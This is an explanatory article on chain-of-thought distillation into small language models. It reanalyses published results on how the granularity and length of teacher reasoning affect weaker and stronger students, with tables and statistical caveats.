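# Does detailed step-by-step reasoning help stronger language models and simpler reasoning help weaker ones?

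## What does it mean to train a model on step-by-step reasoning?

A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have from a few hundred million to many hundreds of billions of them. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of general text. Developers then usually train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, each a request with a good response, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both stages adjust the parameters to make the next token in the training text more probable.

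A training example for a maths problem can contain only the answer, or it can include the working. The working is a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Training a model to reproduce both the working and the answer is called CoT supervision. If another model, usually a larger one, wrote the working, this is called CoT distillation. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. People want small students because large models are expensive to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory and five high-end graphics processors, according to *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

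In February 2025, two groups reported that the best kind of teacher solution depends on the student. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that stronger students gained from finer detail while weaker ones did better with simpler solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar difference between stronger and weaker students when solutions were long or came from large teachers. Both claims depend on what "detailed" and "strong" mean, and each word can mean several things.

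### Where the method came from

Interest in written reasoning goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They did no training. They put eight worked examples before a question, and the model followed their style, reasoning before it answered. This helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they gave only an answer.

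Since prompting failed with small models, several groups tried training them instead. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on solutions from the 175-billion-parameter version. The smaller model had solved 5% of a set of arithmetic word problems when prompted to think step by step, and it solved 33% after fine-tuning. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) raised the score of T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on the grade-school maths test GSM8K from 8.11% to 21.99%.

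Even in early work, written reasoning was not always better training material than the answer alone. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) trained smaller student models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% after training on bare answers, 50.0% after training on one written solution per question, and 67.0% after training on thirty different solutions per question.

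### The procedure, step by step

The starting point is a set of problems $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$. The teacher receives each problem and writes some reasoning $\hat{r}_i$ and an answer $\hat{y}_i$. A script compares the teacher's answer with the known one and drops every solution where they differ. In the notation of Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, what remains is

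$$\mathcal{D}_{CoT} = \{(x_i, \hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i) \mid \hat{y}_i = y_i\}.$$

The filter can remove a lot of data. Magister and colleagues kept 5,337 of 6,725 GSM8K problems, even though they showed the teacher the correct answers in advance. Seeing the answers raised the teacher's success rate from about 60% to 79%, mostly because it then fixed solutions with a missing or wrong step. Li, Hessel and colleagues discarded 34% to 45% of their teacher's solutions, depending on the test.

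The filter also checks only the answer. Ho and colleagues warn that a correct answer can come from incorrect reasoning, especially in multiple-choice tests, where a teacher can pick the correct letter by luck. This probably happens less often in maths problems with free-form answers. Wei and colleagues read fifty GSM8K solutions in which a large model had reached the correct answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two.

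The last step is the fine-tuning itself. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in K} -\log P_{\mathcal{S}}(\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $K$ is the set of problems whose solutions passed the filter, and $P_{\mathcal{S}}(\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student $\mathcal{S}$, given the problem $x_i$, would write exactly the teacher's reasoning followed by the teacher's answer. The negative logarithm of this probability acts as a penalty, which is zero for a solution the student was certain to write and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The whole expression adds up these penalties over all the retained solutions and is usually called the negative log-likelihood.

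Because the student writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If $w_1, \ldots, w_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's solution, then

$$-\log P_{\mathcal{S}}(\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i \mid x_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P_{\mathcal{S}}(w_t \mid x_i, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is the surprisal of one token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. An unexpected token therefore adds much more to the loss than an expected one, whether it expresses a mathematical idea or is only a choice of wording.

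This formula doesn't specifically reward the student for being right. The answer is a handful of tokens at the end of a text that may be anywhere from a hundred to several thousand tokens long, so nearly all the terms concern the wording of the reasoning. Also, during training the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but afterwards it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

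The student sees only the teacher's text. In an older form of distillation, it would instead match the full set of probabilities that the teacher assigned at every position, which carries more information. According to Kajitsuka and colleagues, CoT distillation seldom works that way because companies often keep those probabilities private and models from different families split text into different tokens. Research on the older form found a capacity gap, meaning that distillation can work worse when the teacher is far more capable than the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues caution that analyses of this gap do not carry over straightforwardly to training on text.

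### How researchers grade the student

After training, the student gets new problems and its score is the share of final answers that are correct. Six tests come up repeatedly in this literature:

- GSM8K has grade-school word problems, about 7,400 for training and 1,300 for testing.
- MATH has harder problems in seven topics, among them algebra, geometry and number theory, and its 7,500 training problems are a common source of material for distillation.
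- AMC is an American high-school mathematics competition, and the 2023 problems serve as the test.
- AIME is the invitational exam for students who do well on the AMC. Researchers mostly use the 2024 problems.
- OlympiadBench collects olympiad-level problems, of which the studies here use the English mathematics portion.
- BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200. Many are not mathematics: one asks for a list of words in sorted order, another for the whereabouts of objects that people keep swapping.

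Some of these tests are very small. The AIME scores that Li and colleagues report move in steps of 3.3 points and the AMC scores in steps of 2.5, which corresponds to tests of 30 and 40 problems. They average five tests with equal weight, so one AIME problem shifts a student's overall score by about two thirds of a point. A difference of a point or less between two students is therefore weak evidence on its own that one is better.

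### What counts as detailed reasoning

Chen and colleagues give two solutions to a problem about a town of 684 people that grows by 25%, after which 40% of the population moves away. The simple one multiplies 684 by 1.25 to get 855, then multiplies 855 by 0.60 to get 513. The detailed one calculates that 25% of 684 is 171, adds this to 684 to get 855, calculates that 40% of 855 is 342, and subtracts this from 855 to get 513. The method is essentially the same, but the detailed solution uses four calculations instead of two. The simple solution does not state that growing by 25% means multiplying by 1.25, so a student that has not learned this elsewhere has to infer it from the numbers.

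Granularity is how finely a solution is broken into explicit steps, with the method held roughly fixed. Chen and colleagues define a more granular solution as one with more steps and more tokens in each step, so their definition also includes a second kind of detail, length. But a text can get longer through repetition or filler without explaining anything more. When they padded terse solutions with filler to the length of detailed ones, the padding did not reproduce the benefit of the real steps.

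Li and colleagues use "long CoT" to mean reasoning that is both longer and more reflective. The model tries an approach, expresses doubt about it, checks a result, goes back, and tries something else, with words like "wait" and "alternatively" marking the changes of direction. A short CoT is a direct, concise solution of the kind that an ordinary instruction-tuned model gives. Dividing the solution to the population problem into finer steps doesn't make it a long CoT, because it still proceeds directly to 513. Long and short CoTs also differ in length much more than detailed and terse solutions do. In the padding test, the detailed GSM8K solutions averaged 138 tokens and the terse ones 101. In the work on long CoT, responses averaged about 3,385 tokens after training on long solutions and 576 after training on short ones.

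Text of this kind was scarce until recently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that solutions written by people tend to leave out the reflection and checking. DeepSeek produced such text through reinforcement learning. A model attempted problems many times without example solutions to imitate, a rule checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. During training, the responses grew to thousands of tokens and began to include checking and backtracking. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the finished model, R1, used an average of 8,793 tokens for thinking, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 711 tokens for its whole response.

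DeepSeek released R1's parameters in January 2025, so anyone with the hardware could use it to generate thousands of long solutions. DeepSeek also used 800,000 samples from R1 to fine-tune six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Other open reasoning models could also supply long solutions, and Li and colleagues took most of theirs from QwQ-32B-Preview. From then on, long CoT was an ordinary option for training a small model, and whether a small model could use it became a practical question.

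The remaining sense of "detailed" refers to the size of the teacher model and has little to do with detail. Li and colleagues also compared solutions from a large teacher with solutions from a small one, such as the 72-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both write short CoT. The larger teacher may choose cleverer methods, phrase things differently or skip obvious steps. Skipping steps would make its solutions less detailed in the first sense. If a student learns poorly from a large teacher, any of these differences could be the reason.

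### What counts as a strong student

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model's strength, but it can mislead badly when comparing different model families. Chen and colleagues trained several students, including BLOOM 3B, with roughly three billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B, with roughly one billion. After training on answers without reasoning, BLOOM solved 5.0% of a set of simple arithmetic problems and Llama solved 37.7%. Llama is the newer model and had far better pretraining. Chen and colleagues often use "stronger" in this second sense, to mean that a student comes from a newer family with better pretraining.

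Comparisons inside one family avoid that problem. Li and colleagues used six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as well as four Llama models. Even within a family, a larger model generally retains more mathematics from its pretraining. Knowledge of the task is therefore a third sense of strength, and a model can have more of it without being bigger. The study also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version of the same size specialised in mathematics. The specialised model was at less of a disadvantage when trained on long CoT, and the team conjectures that limited knowledge of the subject is a key part of what holds small students back.

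The claim that stronger students need more detailed reasoning has twelve possible versions, because there are four kinds of detail and three kinds of strength. Evidence for one version need not support another. For example, even if BLOOM 3B learns best from fairly coarse steps, a recent model of the same size might still learn from R1's long solutions, because its preparation is different and so is the kind of detail in the solutions.

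## What happened when the same solutions were written at six levels of detail?

Of the kinds of detail, granularity has the cleanest experiment. Chen and colleagues had one teacher model, GPT-4o, write six solutions to every training problem, from terse to very detailed. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model on the solutions at each level of detail. If stronger students need more detail, their scores should peak at a higher level than those of weaker students.

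They used seven student models. Four are BLOOM models from 2022, with 560 million, 1.1 billion, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The other three are Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, all from 2024. They trained every student with the same settings, for three passes through its training set.

Four of the seven datasets are mathematical. SVAMP has short arithmetic word problems, AQuA-RAT has algebra problems with five possible answers, and the other two are GSM8K and a sample of MATH with about 1,300 training problems. The remaining three datasets test commonsense, meaning everyday knowledge and reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question, OpenBookQA offers four, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Several test sets are small, with 254 problems in AQuA-RAT, 290 in StrategyQA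 and 300 in SVAMP.

### One prompt for all six levels

Chen and colleagues needed some trial and error to get six versions whose level of detail changed in a regular way. They first asked the model for the shortest possible solution and then had it add detail level by level, but forcing brevity led to mistakes, and the detail did not grow steadily. They also tried starting with the fullest solution and cutting it down, but the full solutions often had too little detail to be shortened several times.

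Including an example in the prompt worked. GPT-4o first wrote a sample problem with a solution at each of the six levels. Every later prompt contained that sample, a training problem and the problem's correct answer, and GPT-4o returned all six solutions in a single response. The prompt defines the levels largely by comparison with each other. Level 1 gives only the most essential steps, Level 2 adds some intermediate calculations, and Level 3 includes all the necessary ones. Level 4 covers the same steps in more detail. Level 5 adds sub-steps, clarifications and checks, and Level 6 covers "all possible aspects and sub-steps" at much greater length. The prompt also includes instructions to make the word counts differ as much as possible and to end every solution with the given answer.

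Because the prompt supplied the answer, the teacher could write a usable solution to almost every problem at every level, so the six training sets covered the same problems. If the solutions had instead been filtered for correct answers, as is usual, the terse level might have lost more of the hard problems than the full one, and a student's score would then have depended on which problems were left. In a few cases the teacher refused a question on safety grounds, and the student trained on the answer alone.

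Giving the teacher the answer can also make its solutions worse training data, as later work found in a different setting. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems with two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions from both and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set. On 500 MATH problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on solutions written with it scored 78.9%. On GSM8K the scores were 95.4% and 90.5%. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science showed no such loss. Most of the drop came from the instruction to work towards the answer. When the prompt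 still contained the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the MATH score was 90.7%.

The granularity prompt falls between these cases, since it requires the teacher both to think step by step and to reach the given answer. Its solutions may be worse training material than GPT-4o could have written without being given the answer. But all six levels share this weakness, so it would be more likely to lower every score than to create a difference between levels. Qwen3-8B was also an excellent solver before the experiment, so its scores had much further to fall than BLOOM's.

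A more direct worry is that the levels may not be levels of granularity. Chen and colleagues print GPT-4o's six solutions to one problem, which asks how many sequences of picks are possible if a teacher picks one of 11 students at random in each of four lessons a week. The answer is $11^4 = 14{,}641$. The Level 4 solution calculates $11 \times 11 = 121$, then $121 \times 11 = 1{,}331$, then $1{,}331 \times 11 = 14{,}641$. Level 2 has the same three products. Level 6 explains at more length that there are 11 choices in each lesson, but goes from $11^4$ to 14,641 in one step, so a student would see less arithmetic there than at Level 2. The number of numbered steps doesn't rise steadily either. From Level 1 to Level 6, it is 5, 5, 4, 6, 6 and 5.

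This is only one example, and the corresponding solutions from Llama 3 70B, another teacher in the study, show the most arithmetic at Level 6. But all the granularity scores used GPT-4o as the teacher, and its upper-level solutions may differ from its middle-level ones more in how much they explain than in how finely they break down the arithmetic. The levels also differ only modestly in length. Level 5 solutions are on average 37% longer than Level 1 solutions on GSM8K and 45% longer on AQuA-RAT.

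### Scores on grade-school maths

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each of three students solved after training at each level, with the standard deviation between repeated runs, both rounded to one decimal place. Chen and colleagues chose these three students as representative.

| Student | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
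| BLOOM 3B | 18.2 ± 0.6 | 22.3 ± 1.1 | **23.8 ± 0.7** | 22.6 ± 0.9 | 22.5 ± 0.9 | 20.9 ± 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 1.0 | 53.4 ± 0.3 | 52.7 ± 0.1 | 53.4 ± 0.8 | **53.5 ± 1.5** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.6 ± 1.6 | 62.3 ± 1.4 | 62.6 ± 0.8 | **63.5 ± 0.2** | 62.3 ± 1.2 | 61.0 ± 0.3 |

All three models, including the weakest, do worst at Level 1. BLOOM 3B gains 5.6 points between Level 1 and Level 3, then loses about 3 by Level 6. This is the non-monotonic relationship described in the study's abstract, in which more detail helps up to a point and then hurts. The abstract also describes weaker models as "performing better with simpler CoT supervision", but on GSM8K "simpler" can only mean simpler than Level 6. The body of the paper more carefully describes weaker models as peaking at intermediate levels.

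The strongest student, Llama 3.2 3B, follows the same pattern, gaining 3.9 points up to Level 4 and then losing 2.5. The standard deviations at Levels 4 and 6 are small, so the loss is unlikely to be noise. Gemma is the only one of the three that does best at Level 6, but its accuracy is nearly flat from Level 3 onward. Its unrounded score is only 0.08 points higher at Level 6 than at Level 3, a difference of about one test problem. The four students not shown in the table all peak at Level 3 or 4. So on the largest maths test, the best level hardly depends on the student.

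Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied a different property in *MI-Distillation*, blending a teacher that writes short chains of thought with one that writes long ones. Their 3-billion-parameter students also usually did best with an intermediate blend.

### Averages over all seven datasets

One dataset is limited evidence, so the next table averages Chen and colleagues' printed scores across all seven, giving each dataset equal weight. Their study does not report these averages. Students are listed from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring.

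| Student | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | **24.1** | 23.4 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 28.2 | 29.0 | **29.2** | 28.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 29.9 | 30.1 | **30.9** | 30.4 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| BLOOM 3B | 33.6 | 34.5 | 34.4 | **34.9** | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | **46.4** | 45.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 |
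| Gemma 2B | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 54.1 | **56.2** | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 59.1 | **60.0** |

The claim that detailed reasoning helps stronger models and simpler reasoning helps weaker ones looks better supported here. Of the three representative students, BLOOM 3B scores highest at Level 4, Gemma at Level 5 and Llama 3.2 3B at Level 6. The two strongest students score 1.0 and 1.4 points higher at Level 6 than at Level 1, while the other five score 0.2 to 1.6 points lower.

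How much of this could be chance? The SVAMP scores fall on multiples of a ninth of a point, which is what three runs on a 300-problem test would produce, so each printed score is probably the mean of three runs. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation on dataset $d$, and the runs are independent, the standard error of a seven-dataset average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{s_d^2}{3}}.$$

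For these students, the standard error of each score is between a quarter and a half of a point, and the standard error of the difference between two levels is around half a point. BLOOM scores 0.1 points higher at Level 4 than at Level 5, Gemma scores 0.5 higher at Level 5 than at Level 3, and Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.6 higher at Level 6 than at Level 3. These differences are too small to establish which level is best for any of the three models.

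Even if all six levels were equally good, noise would put the best score above the worst by about two and a half standard errors on average, or a little under one point here. The gaps are 1.5 points for BLOOM 3B, 2.1 for Gemma and 2.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. So the level probably matters somewhat for these students, though we can't tell with much confidence from these data which level is best. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for each dataset need the same caution, because they compare a student's highest score with its lowest. The largest, an 80% improvement for BLOOM 1.1B on SVAMP, is a rise from 7.2% to 13.0%.

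### Maths and commonsense differ

The average over all the datasets hides a large difference between the maths and commonsense tasks. The following table, also recalculated from the printed scores, shows the four maths datasets separately from the three commonsense ones.

| Student | Best level, maths | Best level, commonsense | Change from Level 1 to 6, maths | Change from Level 1 to 6, commonsense |
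|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 3 | 1 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 3 | 1 | +1.4 | −3.4 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 4 | 2 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| BLOOM 3B | 4 | 1 | +2.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 5 | 1 | +3.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 3 | +2.0 | +0.6 |

On commonsense questions, almost every student does best when trained on the tersest or second-tersest solutions, and six of the seven do worse when trained on the most detailed ones. The BLOOM models lose about three points, much more than noise would explain. CommonsenseQA accounts for much of this: BLOOM 3B falls from 57.4% at Level 1 to 51.6% at Level 6, and BLOOM 1.1B from 49.1% to 41.5%. In maths, BLOOM 3B gains about as much as Llama 3.2 3B does from training on Level 6 instead of Level 1. The low overall scores of weak students at Level 6 therefore come mostly from commonsense tasks.

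The study's best evidence for the headline claim is in the maths column. As the students get stronger, the best level of detail rises from 3 to 6 and never falls. Shuffling these seven best levels among the students at random would put them in order only once in 630 tries on average. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted beforehand that the pattern would be neat in maths and absent elsewhere. Still, the pattern across all seven students deserves more weight than any single student's peak.

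The trend is also fragile. The BLOOM models solve between 1.7% and 3.5% of the MATH problems at every level, fewer than they solve after training on answers alone. On AQuA-RAT they score between 19% and 27%, where guessing would get 20%. A student that cannot do a task at all has no best level of detail for it, so BLOOM's results on these two datasets are mainly noise. Without both datasets for every student, the best levels are 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 5 and 6. The two strongest students still do best with more detail, but the best level no longer rises steadily with student strength.

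Llama 3.2 3B's place at the top depends on one small test, SVAMP, where it scores 74.3% at Level 6 and 69.8% at Level 5, a difference of about 14 problems out of 300. Without SVAMP, its best level would be 4 in maths and 3 over the remaining six datasets. It does worse with the fullest solutions than with intermediate ones on GSM8K, as shown above, and on MATH, where it falls from 20.3% at Level 4 to 18.2% at Level 6. It also loses 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA between Level 3 and Level 6. The claim that "stronger models benefit from higher granularity" is therefore true of this model only on some tasks.

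Even if the pattern is real, it makes little practical difference in maths. Every student would score within 1.1 points of its best maths average if trained on Level 5 solutions.

### Which kind of strength?

Chen and colleagues describe the students that gain from finer detail as "stronger and more recent", but their design cannot separate strength from recency because all the weakest students are BLOOM models from 2022 and all the others come from 2024. The newer models differ from BLOOM in the amount and kind of their pretraining text, probably in how many worked solutions it contained, and in how they split text into tokens. Any of these differences could change how much explanation a student needs.

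Comparisons within a model family avoid most of this, and they lean towards the claim that detailed reasoning helps stronger models and simpler reasoning helps weaker ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the best levels for maths are 3, 3, 4 and 4 for BLOOM, and 5 and 6 for Llama. However, the Llama comparison involves only two models, and Llama 3.2 1B's maths average hardly varies, staying between 32.5% and 33.3% at every level.

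Which student is stronger also depends on the subject. Llama 3.2 3B is the best student overall, but Gemma 2B beats it by 1.7 to 4.7 points at all six levels on MATH, which tests competition-style maths. Gemma, the stronger student there, does best at Level 3, scoring 24.4% compared with 21.0% at Level 6.

Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) also tested the two extreme levels in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, a paper on whether groups of users could pool their conversations with one model to train another. They reused the definitions of Level 1 and Level 6, with Llama 3 70B as the teacher, and trained T5-base, an older and much smaller Google model, on AQuA-RAT and the three commonsense datasets, singly and in pairs. The differences between terse and full solutions were generally small and showed no clear trend.

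Level 1 did not win, even though T5-base is a weak student. It should have won if detail easily overwhelmed weak students, and the BLOOM models' commonsense losses would also suggest that outcome. Libon and colleagues used a different teacher and only one student, so their result can't show whether the preferred level of detail changes with the student's strength. But it does suggest that too much detail does not hurt every weak model.

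### Separating detail from length

A more detailed solution is also longer, so the student generates more tokens before it answers, and those extra tokens might help regardless of what they contain. Chen and colleagues checked this with the padding test mentioned earlier. They extended each Level 1 solution to about the length of the Level 5 one by repeating text from it just before the final statement of the answer, then trained Gemma 2B on the results.

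| Training solutions | GSM8K score | GSM8K length in tokens | AQuA-RAT score | AQuA-RAT length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 47.6 | 101 | 40.2 | 149 |
| Level 1 with filler | 46.6 | 143 | 37.8 | 220 |
| Level 5 | 52.9 | 138 | 42.5 | 216 |

A student trained on the padded solutions scores 6.3 points lower on GSM8K and 4.7 lower on AQuA-RAT than one trained on the Level 5 solutions, even though the padded solutions are slightly longer. This control is convincing evidence that length alone does not explain why Gemma gains from detail.

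This experiment cannot support finer conclusions. The filler seems to lower scores slightly, by 1.0 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on AQuA-RAT, but these scores come without standard deviations. In the main experiment, Gemma scored 49.7% on GSM8K after Level 1 training, 2.1 points higher than in the supposedly identical condition here. That discrepancy is larger than the 1.0-point drop from the filler. The filler is also repeated text, which may teach a student to repeat itself and could cancel out some of the benefit of having more tokens.

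Gemma is also a student that does well with detail. The control addresses why scores rise between Level 1 and Level 5, but the claim about weaker students is about why scores fall at the upper levels. BLOOM might do badly at Level 6 because the explanations are too fine-grained, or because longer solutions leave more room for error. Padding BLOOM's best solutions to the length of Level 6 would have tested which explanation is right, but the study didn't do this.

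### Do students share the teacher's preferences?

Chen and colleagues also use correlations to argue that the right level of detail depends on the student. They calculated the Pearson correlation $r$ between GPT-4o's accuracy and each student's accuracy across all datasets and levels. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. It was 0.52 for BLOOM 3B, 0.75 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.82 for Gemma 2B and 0.89 for Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that the levels of detail that work best for stronger students are more similar to those that work best for the teacher.

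However, the plot mixes two sources of variation. Scores differ between levels of the same dataset, which is relevant to granularity, and between datasets, because some are harder than others. The differences between datasets are much larger. Llama 3.2 3B averages 19% on MATH and 79% on OpenBookQA, but its best and worst levels on any one dataset differ by at most 8.4 points. More than 99% of the variance in its 42 printed scores (seven datasets at six levels each) is between datasets, and the same is true of BLOOM 3B.

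A correlation over such data almost entirely measures whether the same datasets are difficult for the teacher and the student. It could be close to 1 even if, on every task, the level that worked best for the student worked worst for the teacher.

BLOOM's correlation is then low because the model is bad at arithmetic, so its scores rank the tasks in a different order from the teacher's. BLOOM 3B scores around 22% on SVAMP and GSM8K, which are easy for GPT-4o, and between 54% and 60% on the commonsense datasets, where lucky guesses help. To study preferred detail, one would have to calculate the correlation over the six levels within each dataset and then compare students. With six noisy points per dataset, the answer would probably be very uncertain.

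### The format of the solution

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its solutions in three other formats while keeping the original steps. Least-to-most turns the solution into a series of sub-questions and answers. Rephrase-and-respond restates and expands the question before solving it. Symbolic CoT translates the reasoning into logical notation, with named variables and symbols such as $\forall$ and $\exists$.

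They conclude that format matters little for small students. That fits the least-to-most results on GSM8K, where no student's score changes by more than 1.5 points. Rephrasing the question helps all seven students slightly on OpenBookQA, with Llama 3.2 3B going from 78.8% to 82.0%. However, least-to-most lowers Gemma's score on AQuA-RAT by 6.6 points, and symbolic notation lowers BLOOM 3B's score on OpenBookQA from 54.9% to 41.1%. No change of granularity on any dataset affects a student's score that much. It would be more accurate to say that students can handle different layouts of ordinary prose on most tasks but do badly with formal logic.

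An egg-selling problem from GSM8K shows how a model can go wrong with symbolic notation. BLOOM 3B correctly calculates that nine eggs remain for sale, but then multiplies the two-dollar price by 13, the result of an earlier subtraction. Gemma, trained on the same format, gets the right answer of 18 dollars.

### Who gains most from written reasoning

Chen and colleagues also compared students trained on written reasoning with students trained on answers alone. They report that stronger students gain more from CoT, which they call a Matthew effect. In maths, averaged over the six levels, CoT training raises Llama 3.2 3B's GSM8K score from 9.3% to 61.9%, BLOOM 3B's from 4.6% to 21.7%, and BLOOM 560M's only from 3.9% to 8.0%. For these students, adding written reasoning to the training data raises scores far more than any change in its level of detail.

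On commonsense tasks the effect is much less regular, and CoT training sometimes lowers the score. Gemma scores 69.9% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone, and between 66.0% and 68.7% after training on reasoning, depending on the level of detail. BLOOM 1.1B on OpenBookQA, and BLOOM 560M and 1.7B on StrategyQA, also score higher after training on answers alone than at any of the six levels. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, and both students score barely above chance on them with either kind of training.

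CommonsenseQA even reverses the Matthew effect. Written reasoning raises BLOOM 3B's score by 34 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 10, but lowers Gemma's by 2.5. However, BLOOM 3B's baseline is suspiciously low. After training on answers alone, it scores 20.6%, about what guessing among five options would give, while the smaller BLOOM 1.1B scores 41.7% after the same training. The larger model evidently failed to learn the task from answers alone, so most of its apparent gain from reasoning may only reflect a training run that went badly.

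## Do small students also learn less from long reasoning and from large teachers?

Long CoT changes the method of a solution as well as its level of detail, whereas the granularity experiment kept the method roughly fixed. Li and colleagues give two solutions to the problem of summing the positive odd divisors of 60. The short one factorises 60 as $2^2 \times 3 \times 5$, drops the 2s, and adds the divisors of 15 to get $1 + 3 + 5 + 15 = 24$. The long one lists all twelve divisors of 60, picks out the odd ones and adds them to get 24. It then uses a second method, multiplying $(1+3)(1+5)$, and confirms that the result is also 24.

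The long solution contains a slower method, a second method and a check, but none of these breaks the short solution into finer steps. If small students do badly with long CoT, the reason could therefore be its length, changes of approach or conversational style, and not only its amount of detail.

### The long CoT gap

Li and colleagues trained ten students, all instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions to problems from the MATH training set, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones, and the team kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. They trained one copy of each student on the long solutions and another on the short ones, for two passes through the data. They tested each copy on five mathematics benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K, AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench.

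The long CoT gap is the difference between the two average scores:

$$\Delta_{Long} = P_{Long} - P_{Short}.$$

A negative gap means the student did better with short solutions. The table's last column is recalculated from the printed scores and leaves out the two smallest tests, AIME and AMC.

| Student | Score after long CoT | Score after short CoT | Long CoT gap | Gap without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
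| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +4.6 |
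| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +1.1 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short CoT, and all five larger ones did better with long CoT. If CoT length made no real difference and each student's result were a coin toss, this exact split would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. The split is the same without the two smallest tests. This pattern is much clearer than any in the granularity results.

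The 0.5B model loses fewer points than the 1.5B model when trained on long CoT instead of short CoT, so the gap in points does not grow steadily as models get smaller. But the 0.5B model also scores lower after short CoT. As a share of that score, the loss is 24% at 0.5B, 21% at 1.5B and 7% at 3B.

### How much depends on a few problems?

Qwen2.5 3B shows how the average is built. Its gaps on MATH, GSM8K, AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, in that order, give

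$$\frac{-4.84 - 1.98 - 6.67 + 0 - 1.93}{5} = -3.08.$$

On AIME, the copy trained on short CoT solved three of the 30 problems and the copy trained on long CoT solved one, a gap of 6.67 points. Because each test counts equally in the average, that two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points.

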